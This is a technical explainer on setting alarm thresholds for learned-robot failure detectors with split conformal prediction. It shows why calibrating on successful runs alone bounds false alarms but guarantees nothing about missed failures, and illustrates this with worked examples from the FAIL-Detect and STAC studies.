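# Calibrating robot failure detectors on successful runs only: what is guaranteed and what is not

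## Learned robot policies and the monitors that watch them

A robot failure detector is a program that runs while a robot works, computes a score at each step that should rise when the attempt is going wrong, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers build such detectors mostly for robots whose behaviour comes from machine learning, since these robots fail in ways that nobody planned for. Many recent methods set the threshold using only recordings of successful attempts. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns past scores into a cut-off with a stated error rate. The guarantee limits how often the detector raises an alarm during an attempt that would have succeeded. Whether there is a similar limit on how often it misses a failure is a separate question, and often a more important one for safety.

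In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot arm that has to pick up a square nut and lower it onto a peg, and recorded how one trained controller failed. Sometimes the nut slipped out of the gripper, either early or late in the attempt. Sometimes it ended up on the peg tilted upward, tilted downward, or only slightly askew. In other attempts, the arm never picked it up.

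### What a learned policy is

A policy is the program that selects the robot's next actions. An engineer can write one by hand for an assembly line, where every part arrives in the same spot. A learned policy is a neural network trained on examples. In imitation learning, human operators steer the arm through the task many times, and training adjusts the network until its commands resemble theirs.

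Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are large policies that also take a written instruction. A VLA begins as a vision-language model, which its developers trained on images and text from the web, and they then train it further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

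At time $t$ the policy receives the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ ("put the nut on the peg") and the robot's own state $q_t$, such as its joint positions. It returns a chunk $A_t$ of the next $H$ actions. The robot executes some of them, takes new images and queries the policy again. In the experiments of *FailureSpot* (2026), the VLA π0 produced 50 actions at a time, and the robot executed five before replanning. OpenVLA, an openly available model, produced one action per step. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from autumn 2026, instead control robot arms by writing and running code, so a detector that reads action chunks would need another signal for them.

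A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. It starts with the nut on the table and ends in success or failure, and a person (or, in simulation, a script) labels the whole attempt accordingly. The label does not show when things went wrong. If the arm moves flawlessly for twenty seconds and then drops the nut, the whole rollout is labeled a failure, including those twenty seconds.

### Why failures come without warning

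Learned policies can perform very well on standard tests and still fail after small changes in conditions. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and both OpenVLA and π0 succeed on more than 90% of its standard version. Kadam and Parsa report that both dropped to 0% in a variant that moved the objects slightly from their training positions. In another variant, a changed camera viewpoint or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. Agia (2026) concludes in a Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, that failures "may arise abruptly and without clear warning", since it is often unclear whether a small change has pushed the policy outside the range where it is reliable.

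The policy also does not reliably signal trouble itself. Imitation trains it to predict an operator's next action, but not whether the attempt will succeed. The arm can miss the nut, close its gripper on nothing and still move to the peg. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested whether OpenVLA's confidence in its own actions drops when an attempt is going to fail. The test used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. On 100 simulated test rollouts, 42 of them failures, the policy's confidence scored 0.45. Simple classifiers trained on the policy's internal activations, using labeled failures, scored 0.61 to 0.64. The activations therefore contain some information about failure, but the confidence values are a poor indicator of it.

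### From a score to an alarm

A failure detector computes a score, $s_t$, at each step of the rollout and raises an alarm the first time $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta_t$. The robot then stops, or a human takes over.

Designers differ about what the score should measure. Xu and colleagues got their best results from a model of camera and joint readings during successful demonstrations. The score is high when the current situation looks unlike any of them. In one rollout with a nut, it jumped when the nut slid from the gripper. But a policy may still succeed in an unfamiliar situation, for example with a tablecloth it has never seen. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines an unfamiliarity score with a measure of how much the policy's proposed actions vary across many samples, and raises an alarm only if both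 are high. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also uses two scores, one for unfamiliar internal activations and one for disagreement between successive action chunks, but raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. With the thresholds held fixed, requiring both scores to be high gives fewer false alarms but more missed failures than requiring only one.

Other detectors learn the score from failures too. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on rollouts labeled as successes or failures. The network reads a VLA's internal activations and outputs a number that rises as failure becomes more likely.

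The threshold can stay constant or vary over the rollout, and the choice affects how early the detector raises an alarm. Agia's consistency score, called STAC, adds up the disagreement between successive action plans as the rollout proceeds. A constant threshold has to sit near the total that a successful rollout reaches by its end, so a failing rollout has to accumulate an unusually large total before it triggers an alarm. When Xu and colleagues applied STAC to the nut task, successful rollouts took 151 steps on average, but the alarms came at step 352 on average. With a threshold that rises along with the typical successful score, the average alarm came at step 119. Time-varying thresholds assume that rollouts have roughly similar lengths, so Seligmann and colleagues kept theirs constant.

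### Four outcomes and three rates

Each rollout either succeeds or fails, and the detector either raises an alarm during it or stays silent. Suppose the arm attempts the nut task 100 times, with these invented but plausible results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout fails | 14 caught failures | 6 missed failures | 20 |
| Rollout succeeds | 4 false alarms | 76 correct silences | 80 |

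The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of failed rollouts with no alarm, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Each rate is calculated within one row of the table. The denominator of the false-alarm rate is 80, not all 100 rollouts, because only successful rollouts can produce false alarms. Many papers call the detection rate the true positive rate and use the true negative rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

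These counts apply to whole rollouts, as Agia defines them. A failed rollout counts as caught if the detector raises an alarm at any step, and a successful one counts as a true negative only if the detector never raises an alarm. A rollout of several hundred steps gives the detector several hundred chances to raise a false alarm, so the threshold has to be above the highest score in a successful rollout. A threshold tuned to the average step would be far too low.

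Under the same definition, a failure counts as caught even if the alarm sounds after the nut has hit the floor. The early detection rate is stricter and counts only failed rollouts with an alarm at or before the moment the failure begins.

Agia tested STAC on a real wheeled robot that pushed a chair into place, setting the threshold from ten successful rollouts and then testing on ten successes and ten failures. STAC caught eight of the failures and raised one false alarm. Agia also tried adding a second monitor, a commercial vision-language model that judged from video whether the robot was making progress. Together the two monitors caught all ten failures and still raised one false alarm. With ten rollouts of each kind, a single different outcome would have changed the detection rate or the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points.

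### Why successes are plentiful and failures few

Imitation learning relies mainly on successful demonstrations. An operator who fumbles a nut while recording a demonstration will often discard the recording and start over. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, describes most existing datasets as strongly biased toward successful expert demonstrations, with failed and near-failed attempts frequently thrown away or only coarsely labeled.

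One could collect failures by running the finished policy, but this takes longer the better the policy is. At a 90% success rate, 100 failures take about 1,000 rollouts. At 99% they take about 10,000, which at half a minute each is more than 80 hours of robot time, not counting the time to reset the scene between rollouts. When Xu and colleagues had a real two-armed robot fold towels, one policy succeeded in 48 of 50 rollouts (96%). They put both failures into the test set, because the evaluation would have meant little without them.

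Provoking failures on purpose is faster, but Römer and colleagues point out that it endangers the robot and its surroundings, and Godwin adds that some failures damage hardware. People also rightly cut failing attempts short, so the recordings contain little of the failure itself. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a physical-robot experiment with at most 11 failures to learn from on one task and 14 on another. The operator had stopped the failing attempts early, so only 9 to 14% of each recording, about two seconds, came after the failure began.

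Even a large set of recorded failures would be incomplete. In the nut task alone, one policy failed in six different ways in a single simulated scene, and a worn gripper or a change in lighting could add more. That variety is the main reason Xu and colleagues give for building a detector that needs no failure examples.

Failure data is scarce mostly for physical robots, though. In simulation, collecting failures takes only computing time, and Godwin recorded 257 in 500 attempts.

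### Calibration sets and exchangeability

Because of this imbalance, builders set the threshold using successful rollouts of the finished policy. They set some of these rollouts aside as a calibration set, which they don't use to train the detector. A network tends to give lower scores to recordings it trained on than to new ones, so a threshold taken from training data would be too low and cause more false alarms than intended. The builders then compute the score for every calibration rollout and place the threshold near the top of the range. For the nut task, Xu and colleagues used 898 successful rollouts and aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

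Setting the threshold this way is called success-only calibration, even if the detector was trained on failures. The detectors in *SAFE* and *SAFECAST* (2026) learn their scores from both successes and failures, but their thresholds come only from successful rollouts.

The 5% bound on false alarms requires new successful rollouts to resemble the 898 in the calibration set. More precisely, the rollouts must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) identifies exchangeability as the fundamental property that the method requires. If one new success is shuffled in with the 898 calibration rollouts and cannot be identified from the scores, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 899, and the bound follows from that.

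Independent draws from an unchanging source are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. For example, names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable even though each draw affects the next.

In a working robot cell, the condition fails for everyday reasons. The gripper pads wear down and scores rise week by week, or somebody knocks the camera. Xu and colleagues simulated a knocked camera by raising it 10 cm partway through the task, and their original thresholds still worked well. On the real towel-folding robot, they started with a crumpled towel and left an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. With thresholds from the ordinary set-up, most methods got worse, and some flagged nearly every rollout, including successful ones.

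Even if exchangeability holds, success-only calibration uses only successful rollouts, like those in the bottom row of the table of 100 rollouts. A detector with 4 false alarms in 80 successes might catch 14 of the 20 failures or only 2, and the calibration data could be identical in both cases. Agia acknowledges this gap for the chair-pushing monitor, which has a proven bound on false alarms but no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and writes that such a guarantee would also require data from unsuccessful rollouts. The remaining questions are what a builder can promise about a detector whose threshold comes from successes alone, and how many failures it would take to promise more.

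## What calibration on successes proves about false alarms

Suppose a builder has a finished policy, a detector whose score no longer changes, and recordings of $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector. Split conformal prediction turns those recordings into an alarm threshold. The word "split" refers to the division of the data: one part trains the score and the other sets the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the algorithm in general form. For a robot with a constant threshold it has four steps:

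1. Run the detector over each successful rollout and keep only the highest score, $S_i = \max_t s_t^{(i)}$.
2. Choose the false-alarm rate to tolerate, $\alpha$, for example 5%.
3. Sort the $n$ highest scores from smallest to largest, $S_{(1)} \le S_{(2)} \le \dots \le S_{(n)}$.
4. Compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, and use $S_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest, as the threshold.

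With 99 successes and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score and four calibration rollouts score above it.

A run's highest score is enough because the detector raises an alarm during the run if and only if that score exceeds the threshold.

### Why the bound holds

Let $S_{n+1}$ be the highest score of a new rollout that is going to succeed. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. If the rollouts are exchangeable, every ordering of the $n$ calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely. The new score therefore has probability $1/(n+1)$ of taking each of the $n+1$ ranks, from smallest to largest.

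The detector flags the new rollout only if $S_{n+1}$ exceeds $S_{(k)}$. In that case at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, and its rank among all $n+1$ cards is $k+1$ or higher. There are $n+1-k$ such ranks, so

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The inequality follows from step 4, which makes $k$ at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. With 99 calibration successes, a false alarm requires the new score to have one of the top five ranks (96 to 100) out of 100, which has a probability of exactly 5%. Ties cannot raise this probability, because an alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold.

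Rounding up adds less than one to $k$, so the false-alarm probability is less than $1/(n+1)$ below $\alpha$, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) notes for a detector of this kind. With hundreds of successes, the false-alarm probability is therefore very close to $\alpha$.

The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new rollout, and it matters in small samples. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a common shortcut, setting each threshold to the empirical 90% quantile of the highest scores. Taken literally, with ten successes this is the ninth smallest score, and a new success exceeds it with probability 2/11, about 18%. The formula in step 4 selects the tenth smallest instead, which lowers the probability to 1/11, about 9%.

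Statisticians often write the same rule with a p-value, a number that measures how unusual the new rollout is compared with the calibration set. In the version that Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, present, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags the rollout if $\hat p \le \alpha$. A rollout that scores higher than all 99 calibration successes has a p-value of 1/100.

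The proof requires only that the score was fixed before calibration and that the successes are exchangeable. It makes no assumption about the policy, the distribution of the scores or the quality of the detector. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that the proof does not depend on how well the score separates normal from abnormal cases, though this separation determines how many abnormal cases the detector finds.

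### How many successes a 5% bound takes

If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th smallest score, and only an infinitely high threshold would satisfy the formula. This happens whenever $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$. A 5% bound therefore requires at least 19 successes, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. A 1% bound requires at least 99.

Robot experiments often work at this minimum. The detector for surgical robots in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) had 19 successful calibration rollouts per task and a target of 5%, so its threshold was the highest score in the set. One unusual rollout among the 19 can change that threshold a lot. Agia used ten successes for the chair-pushing robot, and with ten the formula can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11, whatever the target.

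Using two monitors raises the number of successes needed to keep the same bound on false alarms. Agia warns that raising an alarm whenever either monitor does can, in the worst case, increase the risk of false alarms. If each monitor has a bound of 5%, the pair has a bound of 10%, because their false alarms may fall on different rollouts. A builder who wants 5% overall could set each monitor's bound to 2.5%, which takes at least 39 successes.

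### The average rate and the rate of one threshold

With 50 successes and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The formula gives a false-alarm probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. This probability accounts for the random draw of both the 50 calibration rollouts and the new one. It is an average over all the calibration sets that the builder might have recorded, so the false-alarm rate for one particular set can be above 5%.

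A builder usually records only one calibration set and then uses the resulting threshold for months. That threshold has a true rate of false alarms, which is the share of successes it would flag if the robot kept running indefinitely under the same conditions. If the 50 rollouts were unusually smooth by chance, the threshold is too low, and the true rate is too high for as long as the threshold is used.

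The true false alarm rate exceeds 5% exactly when the threshold lies below the highest-scoring 5% of all possible successes. This happens when at most one of the 50 calibration scores falls in that top group. The chance that none does is $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, and the chance that exactly one does is $50 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{49}$, or 20.2%. About 28% of builders who follow the procedure correctly will therefore have a threshold that flags more than 5% of successes.

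The general result has a long history in statistics. If the scores are independent and vary continuously, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state it as $\text{Beta}(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For 50 successes and 5%, that is Beta(2, 49), with an average of 2/51. The chance that the true rate exceeds $\alpha$ is a binomial sum:

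$$P(\text{true rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

The table applies this to several calibration sets. The figures are illustrations and assume independent rollouts.

| Calibration successes | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | highest score | 9.1% | 60% | 35% |
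| 19 | highest score | 5.0% | 38% | 14% |
| 50 | second-highest | 3.9% | 28% | 3% |
| 50 | highest score | 2.0% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 59 | highest score | 1.7% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 629 | 31st-highest | 4.9% | 44% | below 0.1% |

With 629 successes, the true false alarm rate exceeds 5% in 44% of cases, more often than with 50. This is because the average rate with 629 is almost exactly 5%, so the true rate is slightly above 5% nearly half the time, though it is almost never far from it. With 19 successes, one builder in seven gets a threshold that flags more than a tenth of all successes.

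The bound from the rank argument is a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive set of clean data and builds a detector on it. The marginal guarantee holds on average across many such companies with different data, but a company whose set was "unlucky" may have a false-alarm rate above the bound. A high-confidence guarantee applies to the specific threshold a company computes from its data. For example, it can guarantee that, with 90% probability over the draw of the calibration data, the threshold's true false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

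The same recordings can support either guarantee. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows that the ordinary procedure already satisfies a high-confidence guarantee for certain pairs of error rate and confidence, which the binomial sum gives. Calibrating to a lower false-alarm rate is enough to get the desired pair. With 50 successes, using the highest score as the threshold instead of the second-highest gives about 92% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Reaching 95% confidence takes at least 59 successes, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. The higher threshold also makes the detector slower to react to failures.

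The exact sum is preferable to Vovk's simpler formula because it requires fewer calibration rollouts. For a 5% false alarm rate at 90% confidence, the exact sum requires only 45 if the threshold is the highest score, while the simpler formula requires more than 460.

The high-confidence version also needs a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for independent draws from one unchanging source and explain that exchangeability alone is not enough, because the sorted calibration scores must settle near the true percentiles. So 59 robot rollouts recorded in one afternoon, with the same towel and lamp, may carry much less information than 59 independent ones.

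### Thresholds that vary over the rollout

Calibrating each time step separately at 5% gives a threshold that follows the typical successful score. But with 30 independent steps, a successful run would pass all of them only 21% of the time. Real scores at neighbouring steps are similar, so more successes pass, but Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021) warn in *The Importance of Being a Band* that the coverage of such a step-by-step band over the whole period can still be far below the intended level.

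Their solution was a band for whole curves, which they applied to records of children's growth. The robot version first divides the calibration successes into two groups. The first group supplies the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a width $w_t$, which can be larger where successful scores vary more. For each rollout $j$ in the second group, the builder finds the largest scaled distance above the average,

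$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{w_t},$$

and takes $h$, the $k$-th smallest of these distances, with $k$ computed from the size of the second group. The threshold is $\delta_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t$. A new rollout crosses it at some step exactly when its own largest distance exceeds $h$, so the rank argument applies as before, with $D$ in place of the highest score. The detectors of Römer and colleagues and in *SAFE* have false-alarm bounds of this type.

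Only the second group counts toward the minimum of 19. If the same rollouts were used for both the average and the distances, the average would fit them better than it would fit a new one, so they would no longer be exchangeable with the new rollout.

Römer and colleagues call a single threshold on the highest score simple but conservative, and a time-varying band tighter. "Conservative" and "tighter" describe the height of the threshold at particular moments. With the same number of calibration rollouts, both methods allow the same probability of a false alarm. A band needs rollouts of similar length, so *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) repeats the final score of shorter rollouts until all have the same length. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold instead, because changed conditions can make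 the robot faster or slower, and step 80 of a new rollout may then correspond to step 60 of the old ones.

### From ships to robot arms

The statistics behind these guarantees date back to the 1940s, when researchers studying tolerance regions asked how large a sample must be before its extremes enclose most of a population. Vovk and colleagues introduced conformal prediction in 1999, and the split version followed in 2002. Both were meant for making predictions, such as a range for an unknown number.

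Conformal prediction was first used for alarms in monitoring ships, when Laxhammar and Falkman (2010) applied it to vessel traffic in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*. The thesis *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications* reports that 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels are typically present in the Baltic Sea, with only a few analysts monitoring them. A detector that flags too many ordinary ships is useless to such a small team, so the main appeal of conformal prediction was a controlled false-alarm rate. In 2011, Laxhammar and Falkman proposed a detector that compares whole trajectories with their nearest neighbours and has a "well-calibrated false alarm rate".

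Researchers later applied the method to cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by computers. *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) mentions a 2022 application by Cai and Koutsoukos to systems such as autonomous vehicles. In 2024, Agia and colleagues used conformal thresholds for learned robot policies in STAC, and by 2026 the practice was routine.

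The ship detectors learned what was normal from ordinary traffic, with no record of whether each voyage went well. Robot builders instead treat success as normal and calibrate on successful rollouts, so their false-alarm bound applies to successes, including ones that look strange. Laxhammar and Falkman had already pointed out that accurate detection may need a fairly large training set that represents all possible normal behaviour, and that such a set might not exist at the outset. This turned out to be a serious difficulty in robotics.

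### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues presented their detector, FAIL-Detect, at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in June 2025. Its score and threshold both come from successful runs alone.

Xu and colleagues compared seven scores they chose with two from earlier work, including STAC. logpZO, the score that jumped when the nut slid from the gripper, was the most consistent. It uses a neural network that learns to turn image features and joint readings from the demonstrations into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance between the network's output and the centre of that distribution, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations. Computing it once takes about 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which has to sample 256 possible action sequences at every step.

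The threshold is a band of the kind Diquigiovanni and colleagues developed, set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. For the nut task, 269 of the 898 successes determined the average and the other 629 determined the band's width, so the last row of the table above describes the nut threshold fairly well if the rollouts were independent.

The simulated tests covered four tasks: the nut task, dropping a can into a bin, passing a hammer between two arms, and assembling a frame from several parts. The two tasks on a real two-armed robot were to fold a towel twice and push it to the corner of the table, and to right a fallen cup and wipe up the spill. Each setting had up to 2,000 test rollouts in simulation but at most 50 on hardware, where a person has to supervise and reset each attempt.

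Xu and colleagues measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. A detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. With a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean a detection rate of 57%. The actual false-alarm rates varied between settings, so this is only a rough guide.

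Both averages are also somewhat optimistic because they combine the best candidate in each setting, chosen using the test results. A builder has to choose one score beforehand and should expect worse results. logpZO did well but not in every setting, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 on hardware.

The hardware figures are also much less certain. In the ordinary spill-cleaning setting, one policy failed in two of 20 test rollouts, so detecting one more or one fewer failure changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points and the balanced accuracy by 25.

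The hardware calibration sets were small too. For towel folding in the ordinary setting, 23 successes determined the band's width, enough for a 5% bound. The spill-cleaning bands each used 12 to 18 successes, and a separate band for towel folding in a changed setting used 13, fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% bound. With 12 successes, even a band drawn at the largest distance has a bound of 1/13, or 7.7%, so the stated 5% level was not guaranteed for those thresholds. Xu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ between 1% and 10%. In simulation, a larger $\alpha$ raised the detection rate and the number of false alarms, as expected. On hardware it made little difference, because with so few rollouts several values of $\alpha$ lead to the same threshold.

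### When the successes change

Like the hardware test with the crumpled towel, the spill-cleaning test changed the towel, giving the robot a green one when all the training towels were white or grey. Xu and colleagues calibrated the thresholds for these tests twice, once on successes from the ordinary setting and once on successes from each changed setting. The many false alarms came with the ordinary-setting thresholds, which at times left almost no successes without an alarm.

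In those tests the robot still succeeded in 58% of attempts with the crumpled towel and, depending on the policy, in 52% or 76% of attempts with the green one. But in these successes it moved slowly or with jitter, and its scores were higher than in ordinary successes. Xu and colleagues suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures.

This does not contradict the proof. The rank argument assumes that a new success is equally likely to take any place among the calibration scores. If nearly all new successes rank at the top, that assumption is false and the conclusion no longer follows. There is also no weaker guarantee, such as a 10% bound for a mild change. The true false alarm rate can be anything up to 100%.

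A drop in the success rate is a poor indicator of how badly the bound fails. Raising the simulated camera cut the frame-assembly policy's success rate from 77% to 53%, yet the ordinary thresholds still worked. The bound depends on whether the scores of the remaining successes change, and a builder can check this only by recording successes in the new setting.

Other papers vary in how cautiously they treat the assumption. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* calibrates on a standard set of simulated tasks and keeps the same thresholds for altered versions. It states that the guarantee "applies only to successful in-distribution rollouts", meaning successes under the original conditions, and reports performance on the altered tasks as a measurement. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* applies thresholds from familiar tasks to unfamiliar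 ones, and claims that exchangeability holds approximately because the scores of successful runs looked similar in both groups. That similarity is a good reason to expect the threshold to work in that experiment, but it makes the 5% false alarm rate an observation about those tasks rather than a guarantee.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds operator behaviour, sensor drift and the correlation of robot measurements over time to the reasons why the guarantee may not strictly hold in deployment. Correlation within a rollout is harmless when each rollout contributes only its highest score, as in this study, but correlation between rollouts can break the guarantee, for example when a gripper wears down a little with each attempt. The study also averaged thresholds over 32 random divisions of its calibration data, which makes the result depend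 less on any one division. However, the rank argument applies to a threshold that is one of the sorted scores, and it does not carry over to an average of several thresholds.

Recalibrating in the new setting restores the bound, as long as the robot stays in that setting. For the crumpled towel, Xu and colleagues used 17 successes from the changed setting, four to compute the average and 13 to set the width. At a success rate of about 60%, collecting 17 successes takes roughly 28 attempts. The 13 used for the width support a bound of 1/14, about 7%, and a 5% bound would need at least 19. The builder also has to notice that the setting has changed. If the scores of new successes drift upward, the extra false alarms will reveal the change. If they drift downward, the false-alarm rate falls and the bound still holds, but the threshold is further above normal behaviour than the builder intended.

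## Why no bound on missed failures follows

The rank argument works for any score, including a useless one. Suppose the detector's score is a random number drawn at the start of each rollout. After calibration on 99 successes, this detector flags 5% of successful rollouts, as the bound allows. It also flags 5% of failures and misses the other 95%, because the random number is unrelated to the outcome. A bound on false alarms therefore cannot imply a useful bound on misses.

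A real score usually does better than a random number, but success-only calibration cannot show by how much.

### The argument step by step

1. The builder computes the threshold from the scores of successful rollouts and nothing else.
2. The proof assumes that a new success is exchangeable with those rollouts. It assumes nothing about the scores of failures.
3. The calibration scores would therefore be equally likely whatever the failures score, so they cannot favour one possibility over another.
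4. One possibility is that nearly all failures score below the threshold.
5. A guaranteed detection rate has to hold in that case too, so it cannot be much above zero.

Suppose two factories run the nut task with the same policy and the same detector. In the first, the arm fails by dropping the nut, and the score jumps every time. In the second, it fails by leaving the nut slightly askew on the peg, and the scores look just like those of successful rollouts. Each factory calibrates the detector on 99 successes. Because the successes have the same distribution in both factories, so do the thresholds, and both factories get the same 5% bound on false alarms. But the detector catches nearly every failure in the first factory and about 5% in the second.

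A formula that computes a guaranteed detection rate from success scores alone gives the same rate for both factories. That rate has to hold in the second factory, so it can be at most 5%. More recordings of successes don't help. With a million of them, the builder would know almost exactly how successful rollouts score but still know nothing about how failures score.

The argument also applies to detectors that learn their score from failures. *FailureSpot* trains on labeled failures but sets its threshold band using held-out successful rollouts of the training tasks. The training makes failures more likely to score high, but the calibration still gives no guarantee about how many of them do.

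### How far detection can exceed the false-alarm rate

Let $P$ be the distribution of what the monitor records during successful rollouts, and $Q$ the distribution during failed ones. Let $A$ be the set of recordings that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and the detection rate is $Q(A)$. If failed rollouts produce the same distribution of recordings as successful ones, then $P = Q$ and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, which is at most $\alpha$. No choice of score or threshold can make the two rates differ, because the recordings contain no evidence of failure.

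Usually the two distributions differ somewhat. Statisticians measure the difference by the total variation distance,

$$d = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

which is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Since an alarm is one such event, its probability under $Q$ can exceed its probability under $P$ by at most $d$:

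$$\text{detection rate} = Q(A) \le P(A) + d \le \alpha + d.$$

The first inequality holds for every threshold, so it also holds on average over the random calibration sets that the marginal guarantee refers to.

This limit is well known outside robotics. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) takes it from hypothesis testing and uses it to bound attacks on private data. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software designed to recognise AI-written essays.

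A small invented example shows how $d$ works. Suppose the monitor's highest score in a rollout can only be low, medium or high:

| Highest score | Share of successes | Share of failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Medium | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| High | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

The distance $d$ is half the sum of the differences, or 0.30. If the detector raises an alarm only for high scores, it flags 5% of successes and catches 30% of failures, which is below the limit of 35%. If it also raises an alarm for medium scores, it flags 30% of successes and catches 60% of failures, which equals the limit. No rule based on this score can exceed the limit, and at many false-alarm rates the best rule falls short of it.

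At very low false-alarm rates, the shortfall can be large. In a privacy problem with $d$ at most 0.10, *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) computed the best possible test at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The limit on the detection rate was 10.1%, but the best test reached only 0.22% to 0.24%.

A builder with only successful runs can't estimate $d$, because that requires recordings of failures. Even a builder who knew that $d$ was large would know only that some detector could separate failures from successes, not that this one does.

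A detector can even do worse than a random score. Römer and colleagues tested STAC, which sums the disagreement between successive action plans, on a simulated task in which an arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. STAC flagged 14% of the successes but only 9% of the failures. They point out that plans also change sharply when a policy commits to one of several good options, such as which block to push first. This also happens in successful rollouts, so a high STAC score on this task is weak evidence of failure.

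### What its developers claim for STAC

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced STAC. The robot executes only the first few actions of each plan before replanning, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC samples many versions of each plan, measures the statistical distance between consecutive sets of samples over the overlapping steps, and adds it to a running total.

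This design makes the false-alarm bound easy to prove. A distance is never negative, so the total never falls. If it crosses a constant threshold at any step, it is still above the threshold at the end. The final total therefore shows whether a rollout ever crossed the threshold, and the rank argument applies to these final totals.

Agia and colleagues write that their calibration "does not guarantee the detection of failures", and that such a guarantee is impossible without either assumptions about the unfamiliar situations or failure data. For the same reason, they can't rule out frequent false alarms on successes in unfamiliar situations. They chose to bound false alarms because a monitor that often raises them is impractical. Agia repeats the point in the 2026 dissertation.

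Experiments by Agia and colleagues show how much detection can vary under the same kind of guarantee. They calibrated STAC the same way for two simulated tasks, with 50 successful rollouts and a target of 5%. In one task, two mobile robots close the lids of a box, and in the other, they place a cover over an object. The researchers then tested STAC under familiar conditions and under altered ones, such as a box of a different size.

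| Task and type of failure | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the box, erratic movements | 99% | 94% |
| Closing the box, steady but wrong movements | 65% | 97% |
| Covering the object, steady but wrong movements | 12% | 93% |

The right-hand column varies little, as the guarantee would suggest. The detection rates range from 12% to 99%, and no one could have predicted this range from the calibration sets. In the covering task, the policy often put the cover in the wrong place, but its successive plans agreed with each other, so the STAC score stayed low.

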